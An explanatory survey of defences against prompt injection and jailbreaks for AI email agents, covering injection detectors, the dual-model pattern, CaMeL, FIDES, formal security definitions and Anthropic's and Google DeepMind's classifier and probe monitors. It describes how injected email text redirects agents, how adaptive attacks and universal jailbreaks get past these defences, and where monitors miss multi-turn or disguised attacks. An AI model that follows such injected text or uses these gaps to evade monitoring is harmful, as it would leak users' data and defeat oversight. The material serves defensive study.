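A detector is a small classifier that reads each email or tool result before the main model does. It looks for attempts to give instructions, whereas the harmful-content classifiers described later look for dangerous subject matter. If the detector flags something, the software either drops that text or stops the task and asks a person. The company can add a detector without changing the model or the prompts.

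A crude detector blocks a list of known phrases, but David C warns against this because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers can similarly learn to react to individual words. Such a classifier might flag an ordinary message like "Please ignore my last email and cancel the order" because "ignore" and "cancel" are also common in attacks.

Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject test in *InjecGuard* to measure this over-blocking. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless text, then picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked them by hand. The table compares each detector's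 false alarms on these texts with the share of real attacks it caught on two other benchmarks.

| Detector | Harmless NotInject texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything that contained a suspicious word. To avoid this, Li and Liu fed their own detector, InjecGuard, every token in its vocabulary one at a time and noted which ones it flagged. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. This cut the false alarm rate on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7%. InjecGuard took about 15 milliseconds per text, compared with almost eight seconds for GPT-4o.

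Training on harmless texts that resemble attacks also helped in a study of email assistants. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) first trained a simple detector on two collections of attacks, and it wrongly flagged 65.2% of the harmless texts in NotInject. Adding NotInject examples to the training data cut this to 0.6%, and the detector caught only slightly fewer attacks on another benchmark. The improvement may not carry over fully to real email, because the training and test examples came from the same small collection.

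Some newer guard models, which screen for unsafe content more generally, also do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for two of them. A third, Granite, flagged 1.8% of texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

### Detectors on real tool results

NotInject consists of short texts written for the test, but an agent's detector mostly reads lists, records and confirmation messages. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, therefore tested 15 detectors on tool-call results from two collections of agent tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, while τ-bench covers customer service. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, once with clean data and once with planted instructions. Any result that differed between the two runs contained an injection.

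The first two columns of figures show false alarms on AgentDojo at each detector's normal setting. The other columns show the share of injections each detector caught when Liu adjusted it to flag 1% of harmless texts. BIPIA is an older benchmark of emails, tables and code. PIGuard is the newer name for InjecGuard.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
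|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard flagged a message that said only that a password had been updated. AgentDojo tasks involve three or four tool results on average, and one false alarm is enough to stop a task, so a detector that flags 30% of harmless results can stop most tasks.

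A good score on one benchmark did not reliably predict a good score on another. PIGuard did best on BIPIA, and its training data included 1,116 complete inputs from that benchmark. It also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had seen in training and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Liu concludes that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data, and recommends testing them on the agent's own tool results.

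For the email assistant, the company would need a sample of its own emails and calendar entries. If PIGuard flagged the company's email as often as it flagged AgentDojo's tool results, it would hold up nearly 3,000 of the 10,000 emails that arrive each day.

A filter can instead remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest of the email. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) found that DataFilter, an existing filter of this kind, protected agents in 78% of tests. Their own filter, which also uses a description of the agent's purpose, protected agents in 85% of tests and affected harmless tasks to a similar degree.

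### Attackers who adapt and the case for cheap defences

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted to these defences defeated many of them, including spotlighting. Most of the success rates above come from fixed sets of attacks, which is why Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds.

Defenders of these methods reply that they take little work to add, cause little delay and still stop ordinary attacks. Datamarking takes a line or two of code and a paragraph in the system prompt, and a detector adds a few milliseconds. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were copied templates, which are fairly easy to stop. David C also recommends marking outside text to make attacks harder, as long as nobody relies on it to stop them.

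Microsoft organised a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which people attacked a simulated email assistant that had several defences. Hashmi and colleagues analysed about 460,000 attempts. The defences detected roughly half, and most of the others failed to make the assistant use a tool. Only 0.72% achieved the attacker's full goal, but that is still about 3,300 successful attacks.

The contest also shows how quickly a detector can become outdated. Hashmi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which attempts would make the assistant use a tool. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if it finds no true cases, was 0.53 when the training and test attempts were drawn at random from the whole contest, but 0.08 when it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second.

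The email assistant's company can reasonably use several of these methods together, since each adds little burden if its false-alarm rate is low. But an outsider can keep sending emails with almost no effort, and one successful injection could send a confidential thread to the wrong person. OWASP therefore advises companies to assume that some injections will get through and to limit what the assistant can do when that happens.

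## Keeping untrusted input away from the part that decides

In the methods from the previous section, one model both reads a stranger's email and chooses the next action. Other designs give these jobs to separate components. The component that chooses actions never reads the email, so even an injection that completely fools the component that reads it cannot start a new action.

### The dual-model pattern

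Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed this split in April 2023. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools, stores each result under a variable name and gives the privileged model only that name.

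Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to summarise the latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, so the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model processes it, and that model cannot delete anything.

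The privileged model may see an answer from the quarantined model only if the controller can check it against a fixed list. For example, if the only possible answers are "invoice", "complaint" and "other", the answer cannot contain an instruction.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. It also fails if an employee pastes part of an email into a request, because the system trusts whatever the employee types. But he expected that the usual alternative, asking people to approve each action, would also fail because users would learn to click "OK" without reading.

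### How CaMeL handles a request

In 2025 Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* pointed out another flaw. The quarantined model can't choose actions, but it supplies values that the actions use, such as an address, and an outsider can trick it into supplying a false one. The paper's system, CaMeL, therefore tracks where every value came from. Willison (2025) explains this in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with an example much like the following one.

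An employee tells the email assistant, "Send the sales report to the address in Anna's email." The privileged model receives only this request and turns it into a short program.

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Anna")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", email, type=EmailAddress)
report = find_file("sales report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

CaMeL then carries out the program in four steps.

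1. **Run the plan.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the program line by line. It accepts only a restricted version of the programming language Python, so it can follow each value from one line to the next.
2. **Label the values.** The interpreter records the source of each value and who may read it. The email came from Anna, and Anna and the employee may read it. The report came from the company's files, and only the sales team may read it.
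3. **Extract the address.** The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. The address gets the same label as the email because it came from there.
4. **Check the policy.** Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the company's rule for that tool. It always allows fetching an email, but it allows sending one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is not on a list of trusted addresses, the interpreter stops and asks the employee.

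The table compares the two designs when the address is not on the list.

| What Anna's email contains | Dual-model pattern | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct address | Sends the report | Asks the employee to approve the address |
| An instruction to forward the whole mailbox | Does not forward it, because the plan has no such step | Does not forward it, for the same reason |
| Text that makes the quarantined model return a thief's address | Sends the report to the thief | Asks the employee to approve the address |

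CaMeL shows the employee the same approval question whether the address is genuine or false, so the employee has to spot the false one. An employee in a hurry may approve the thief's address.

False values can also do harm where no policy applies. An email could make the quarantined model give the wrong meeting time or leave a complaint out of a summary. The plan would run as written, but the employee would act on false information. CaMeL's goals explicitly exclude preventing this kind of harm.

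The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a smaller model can do it, perhaps on the company's own computers. The firm that hosts the privileged model would then see the employees' requests but not the emails.

### Information flow control and FIDES

CaMeL's labels come from information flow control, a technique from the 1970s. Every piece of data carries a label, and anything computed from several pieces gets a label that combines theirs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies the technique with two kinds of label.

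The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and a result keeps only the people who appear on every input's list. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}.

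FIDES checks these labels against two basic policies. The integrity policy allows an action with real consequences only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data. The confidentiality policy allows data to leave only if every recipient already has permission to read it. For each tool, a company can require an action to satisfy both policies or at least one. If satisfying either policy is enough to send email, a false address in Anna's email could send the sales report to another member of the sales team, but not to a stranger.

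CaMeL writes the whole plan before it reads anything. In FIDES, the planner (the model that chooses the tool calls) instead picks each step after the previous one returns a result. FIDES shows the planner trusted results directly and hides untrusted ones in variables. The planner can open a variable to read its contents, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. It can also query a quarantined model about the contents and restrict the form of the answer.

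Suppose an employee says, "If any of my last three emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." The planner has the quarantined model check the emails for such a request and accepts only yes or no as an answer. A company can reasonably let the planner act on that answer, because it is only one bit of information. After a yes, the quarantined model copies the details into a form, and the planner passes the form to the calendar without reading it. An outsider could create a false meeting this way but couldn't make the assistant do anything else.

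The confidentiality guarantee covers data that the system copies, but not what an outsider can infer from its behaviour. If the assistant contacts a supplier only when a confidential email approves a purchase, the supplier can infer the approval from being contacted. Costa and colleagues considered ruling out such inferences, but this would essentially mean forbidding the assistant from taking any publicly visible action after reading something confidential.

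### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, one of the sets of agent tasks Liu used to test detectors, is the usual benchmark for these systems. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes the original version, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. In a May 2025 paper, Costa and colleagues tested three planners on it, using GPT-4o and one fixed type of attack. The basic planner reads everything, the variable-passing planner never opens a variable, and FIDES can open variables and query a quarantined model. The completion rates are for runs without attacks and weight the four groups of tasks equally.

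| Planner | Successful attacks, no policy checks | Successful attacks, with checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Variable-passing | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

Policy checks stopped every attack, even with the basic planner, but they halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES completed some of the lost tasks by hiding text in variables. With checks on for both, its lead over the basic planner in task completion grew from 8 to 16 percentage points when Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger OpenAI model. The best defence without guarantees, which removes tools that a task does not need, let 20 attacks through.

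The zeros depend on two favourable choices. Costa and colleagues reviewed by hand the attacks that appeared to succeed and excluded those that broke no policy, including attacks that only altered text. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real company has no list of the attacks it will face and could easily trust data it shouldn't.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. They cite the 2025 paper without saying which version the figures come from. The result used o3, a later OpenAI model, so it is not directly comparable with the results in the table.

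### Counting the approvals

Comparing completion rates this way makes the undefended agent look better than it is. Many real agents ask a person before taking consequential actions, but benchmarks let the undefended agent act without asking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted how often each type of agent would need approval. The table gives its AgentDojo results with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model.

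| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Uses labels and asks only when an action breaks a policy | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' extension of FIDES, gives the planner the policies so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. Before opening a variable, the planner must also explain why it needs to.

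PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs for the assistant, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten actions. This saves time but makes the decision riskier, because the endorsement covers the whole email, including any text that the mail program does not display.

A similar approach reduces approvals for agents that use a shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks which files and network addresses each command uses, because the effects of a command are hard to predict. The system holds back changes to files until it has checked them against the policies. On a set of office tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a loosely restricted shell that asked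 about every action it could not guarantee to be safe, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

Fewer requests may also lead to better decisions. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding assistant approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of those requests may well be harmless.

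### Tasks that depend on what the assistant reads

These designs work best when the request alone determines the steps. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that the planner needed information from the data in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks and over 40% of banking and messaging tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve following instructions in a file. An injection also consists of instructions in a file, so the system can't use the labels to tell the two apart, and a person has to decide.

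For the email assistant, "summarise this thread" and "send Ben the price list" cause no difficulty, but "do what Anna asks in her email" would need an endorsement every time. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks like this as the deepest open problem for these defences.

CaMeL also requires developers to document the form of every tool's output. The privileged model writes its program before it sees any results, so it has to know in advance what form they will take.

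### Writing and checking policies

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. In CaMeL, each policy is a small Python function that looks at a tool call and the labels on its inputs, then allows or refuses it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacks, using Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, its plan was wrong for 22, and its policies blocked the other 26.

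A policy that blocks a plan at its last step wastes all the work before it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built CaMeLoT, which checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of all the paths the program could take and searches them for one that breaks a rule. One such rule says that on every path, at every step,

send_email is called ⇒ the recipient is trusted.

The plan for Anna's request breaks this rule, because the address comes from the quarantined model. CaMeLoT would reject the plan and show the privileged model the path that failed, so that the model could try to write a better plan.

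CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of 28 AgentDojo policies. Most of the others depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can open a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those policies. But CaMeLoT can enforce rules about a whole plan, such as requiring that someone close every support ticket the agent opens, which CaMeL can't easily express because it checks one call at a time.

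A policy also relies on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specifies how to assign the first label to each piece of incoming data. They note that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

The added security also takes more computation. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

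### Attackers who know the defence

AgentDojo's attacks are older than most of these systems. Narisetty and colleagues argue that blocking every attack in a fixed set is little evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who studies it. Attacks adapted to spotlighting and similar defences, mentioned in the previous section, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve tested.

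A June 2026 test of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, used a small open-weight model and part of the AgentDojo benchmark. Progent reduced the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and attacks designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under standard attack, down from 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

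The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one design of adapted attack, which they acknowledge may have been poor. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES.

### Systems with several agents

Many products divide work among several agents. The email assistant might have one agent that reads the mailbox, another that manages the calendar and a coordinator that gives them instructions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system.

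The problem arises when the coordinator puts text from an email, which its own planner has never read, into its instructions to the calendar agent. The calendar agent treats everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its planner reads the text and may obey it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source of data has this weakness.

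In multi-CaMeL, an agent sends instructions and data separately. The receiving planner reads the instructions, while the data stays in variables and keeps its labels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output.

Tests of five models used a version of AgentDojo with several agents and 949 combinations of task and attack. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Models differed widely without CaMeL, with attacks succeeding 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against the newer GPT-5.5. The tests used no policies on tool calls, so they measured only whether outsiders could change the agents' plans, not whether they could supply false values.

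On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The restrictions seem to hurt stronger models less, so the losses may shrink as models improve.

### Defining security against injection

Unlike a benchmark, a proof can show that no attack will work, but it requires a precise definition of security. The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the user's private data. This would rule out many useful assistants, such as one that answers meeting requests for an employee, because its replies have to depend on the employee's private calendar.

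Dongol uses a weaker definition, relative security, which comes from research on leaks in processors that run instructions before determining whether they are needed. It compares the real assistant with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted text. Let s and s′ be two possible values of the user's private data. The real assistant is relatively secure if, whenever an outsider can use an injection to tell s from s′, they could also tell them apart by sending something to the imaginary assistant.

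Suppose the assistant is allowed to send the employee's free times to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes it send those times reveals nothing that an ordinary meeting request wouldn't. If an injection makes it also send a password reset code, the assistant fails the test, because no meeting request would have revealed the code.

Dongol proves that a simple safeguard meets this definition for any plan. The system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use before the assistant reads its first untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection causes only one tool call and that the moments at which the model follows an injection are fixed in advance. If the system waits until just after the first email, an injection can use the tools before they are withdrawn. The safeguard suits an assistant that only summarises email, but one that has to send replies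 would lose the tool it needs.

Approvals can keep the sending tool available. But if the employee approves only the tool's next use, an injection can use that approval to send a different message. The proof for this case requires the employee to approve the exact message and recipient. Even then, an outsider who can measure when the reply arrives may learn something about the private data.

Dongol checked these results, and others covering 25 example agents, in the proof-checking program Isabelle. The definition covers only leaks, so it would not count an injection that deletes the mailbox without revealing anything. It doesn't cover systems with several agents. It also doesn't measure usefulness, so an assistant that refuses every action would count as perfectly secure.

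### Customers who share a server

Private data can also leak without an injection. A hosting firm usually runs several customers' requests on the same machines to save money. Servers batch requests together and often use prefix caching, as Zhou and colleagues describe. The server keeps its intermediate results for the opening of a text and reuses them when another request starts the same way.

If customers share a cache, an unusually fast answer can reveal that someone else recently sent a text with the same opening. If their requests are processed in batches, one customer's requests can change another's waiting time. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which researchers inferred other customers' prompts from such timing differences. They also cite research showing that someone watching the network can recover the content of encrypted answers from the sizes of the data packets carrying them.

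The email assistant's system prompt is probably more exposed to prefix caching than the emails are, because it comes first in every request. An outsider's text could match an email only if it first matched the entire system prompt. This requirement protects the emails less if the service also uses semantic caching, which matches requests by meaning.

Labels and policies do not prevent these leaks, because they control what the assistant does with data and not how quickly the server responds. A company can avoid shared hosting by running the model in a dedicated environment, as is common in finance, healthcare and government, but it then loses the cost savings of sharing.

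## Screening each exchange as it happens

A real-time monitor scores each exchange (a user's prompt and the model's reply) while the model is still working. It addresses two cases that input isolation does not, when an employee asks for something dangerous and when the model gives a harmful answer to an ordinary request. The monitor is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Most published systems guard chatbots and coding agents against users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks.

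### Where a monitor can look and when it can act

| What the monitor examines | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The input | It can stop a request before the model answers | Some harmful requests look harmless until the model answers them |
| The output | It checks the text that could do the damage | The meaning of a reply can depend on the prompt |
| The whole exchange | It can interpret the reply in light of the prompt | It needs a capable classifier for every reply, which costs more |
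| The activations | The model has already computed them, so the check is very cheap | It needs access to the server and a classifier trained for that particular model |

The prompt-injection detectors described earlier are input monitors too. A monitor can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. The next section covers this kind of monitoring.

An operator also has to decide whether the monitor should block text or only flag it. A blocking monitor must finish before the user sees the text, so a slow one delays every reply, including harmless ones. A monitor that only flags text can run more slowly and use a more expensive model, but the user will already have the answer. If the email assistant only drafts replies, a late flag may still reach the employee before anything leaves the company, but it can't recall messages the assistant has already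 sent itself.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that supports both arrangements. A blocking monitor needs a rule for what happens when it crashes or takes too long. It can fail open, which lets the reply continue unchecked, or fail closed, which stops the reply. Khatri considers failing open suitable for quality monitors, and failing closed suitable for safety checks where an unchecked answer would be worse than an incomplete one.

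### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of blocking monitors that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on most questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic concentrated on these because a person without scientific training would need reliable answers to many questions to build such a weapon.

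The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write thousands of example prompts and answers. Software then translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. The classifiers learn from the resulting examples. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list and generate new examples.

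One classifier checks the prompt, and a second estimates after every token of the reply how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the server stops the reply, though it can't withdraw the part the user has already seen.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One attempt seemed to succeed at first, but it had benefited from a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier triggered.

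The prototype refused many more requests than later versions, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical pair of classifiers. This pair added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, and the paper doesn't show that the practical version would have withstood them.

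### Scoring the prompt and reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, develops a successor in three steps. It starts from a weakness in the older design. An output classifier that never sees the prompt can miss a reply whose harmful meaning depends on that prompt, and an input classifier can miss a request that becomes recognisable as harmful only once the model starts to answer.

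A single exchange classifier replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It checks the prompt, then keeps checking the prompt and reply together as the reply grows. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the new arrangement used 50% more compute.

### What a cascade saves

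The second step was a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computation but does not cause a refusal, so the small classifier can be overcautious.

Let the larger classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The small one costs about a third of a unit, and it escalates about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange is

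1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units,

of which the first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%. Escalating fewer exchanges would therefore save very little. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the cost would fall only from 0.433 to 0.333 units. A large further saving needed a much cheaper first stage.

The single exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole cascade. More than half of the cascade's improvement came from a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier, which alone would have cut compute by a factor of three.

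### How a probe works

The third step provided the cheaper first stage. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input instead of text. As the protected model processes token *t*, the probe computes

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b),

where a_t is the list of activations at that token, w holds a learned weight for each activation and b is a learned constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the score z into a probability of harm between 0 and 1.

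The probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed, so it adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, and one false alarm is enough to stop a reply. During training, the probe therefore averages the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens:

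average score at *t* = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

Suppose 15 tokens score −3 and one scores +8. The high-scoring token on its own gives a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average score of −2.3 gives 9%. If the reply is harmful, many neighbouring tokens should score high, which will keep the average high. Averaging over much more than 16 tokens made the probe less accurate. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that the server has to store only one number per reply.

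Each training label applies to a whole exchange, which caused another difficulty. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences, but only one later turns harmful. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token in proportion to e raised to the power of its average score, so tokens that already look harmful dominate the training. The probe then receives almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

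On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe outperformed the small classifier and almost matched the larger one. It also tended to make different mistakes from the larger one, so combining the two gave better results than either alone. In the final system, the probe screens everything. When it escalates an exchange, the decision rests on

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

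The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, the average compute per exchange is roughly 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system used about one fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

### How well the four versions withstood attack

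Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version. Each tester had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. For each question, a language model wrote a marking scheme based on an unprotected model's answers. A jailbreak passed a question if the answer it produced scored at least half as many marks as the unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it passes more than five of the eight questions.

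| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

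Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the oldest version passed all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One jailbreak did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme achieved this against either cascade, and the final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. However, expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. The paid testers' failure to find one is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

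The ranking of the four versions is also uncertain because the counts are small. If the first and last versions were equally easy to break per query, the last would still do this well by luck about 15% of the time. The campaigns also offered different rewards, and half of the questions changed for the two cascades.

The last column also needs careful reading. Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate in December 2025 by running the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But when they rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before they introduced the new techniques. The probe saved a great deal of money, but refusals rose slightly from 0.036% with the two-stage cascade.

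### Google DeepMind's probes and long prompts

Real traffic may differ from the examples a probe was trained on. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind with probes that examine only the input and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, so they trained most of the probes on short prompts and then tested them on long ones.

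The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, which works badly when a short malicious request accompanies a large amount of code. Suppose the 50 tokens of a malicious request score +6 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is +2.5. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1, nearly the same as it would be without the request.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution but raises more false alarms, because a long harmless prompt offers many chances for a high score. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that averages the scores over each run of ten tokens, using learned weights that reflect each token's importance, and takes the highest of these averages.

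The table shows the percentage of attacks each method missed and the percentage of harmless long prompts it flagged. In a multi-turn attack, the malicious purpose emerges over several messages. In the disguised attacks, a language model had rewritten each request to hide its purpose.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
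|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over the whole prompt | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Probe, weighted average over the whole prompt | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Probe, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Selected probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The selected probe solved the problem of length but still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the disguised ones. The probe with the highest running average looks better on both kinds of attack, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

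The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the researchers also built a cascade that uses the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low and sends the other cases to Gemini. One version made slightly fewer errors than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini products.

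A probe can also contain its own cascade. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary probe, then adds terms for combinations of two activations, three activations and so on. The calculation stops as soon as the probability of harm is clearly high or low. With a cut-off of 10%, for example, it stops if the probability is below 10% or above 90%, and otherwise adds the next set of terms.

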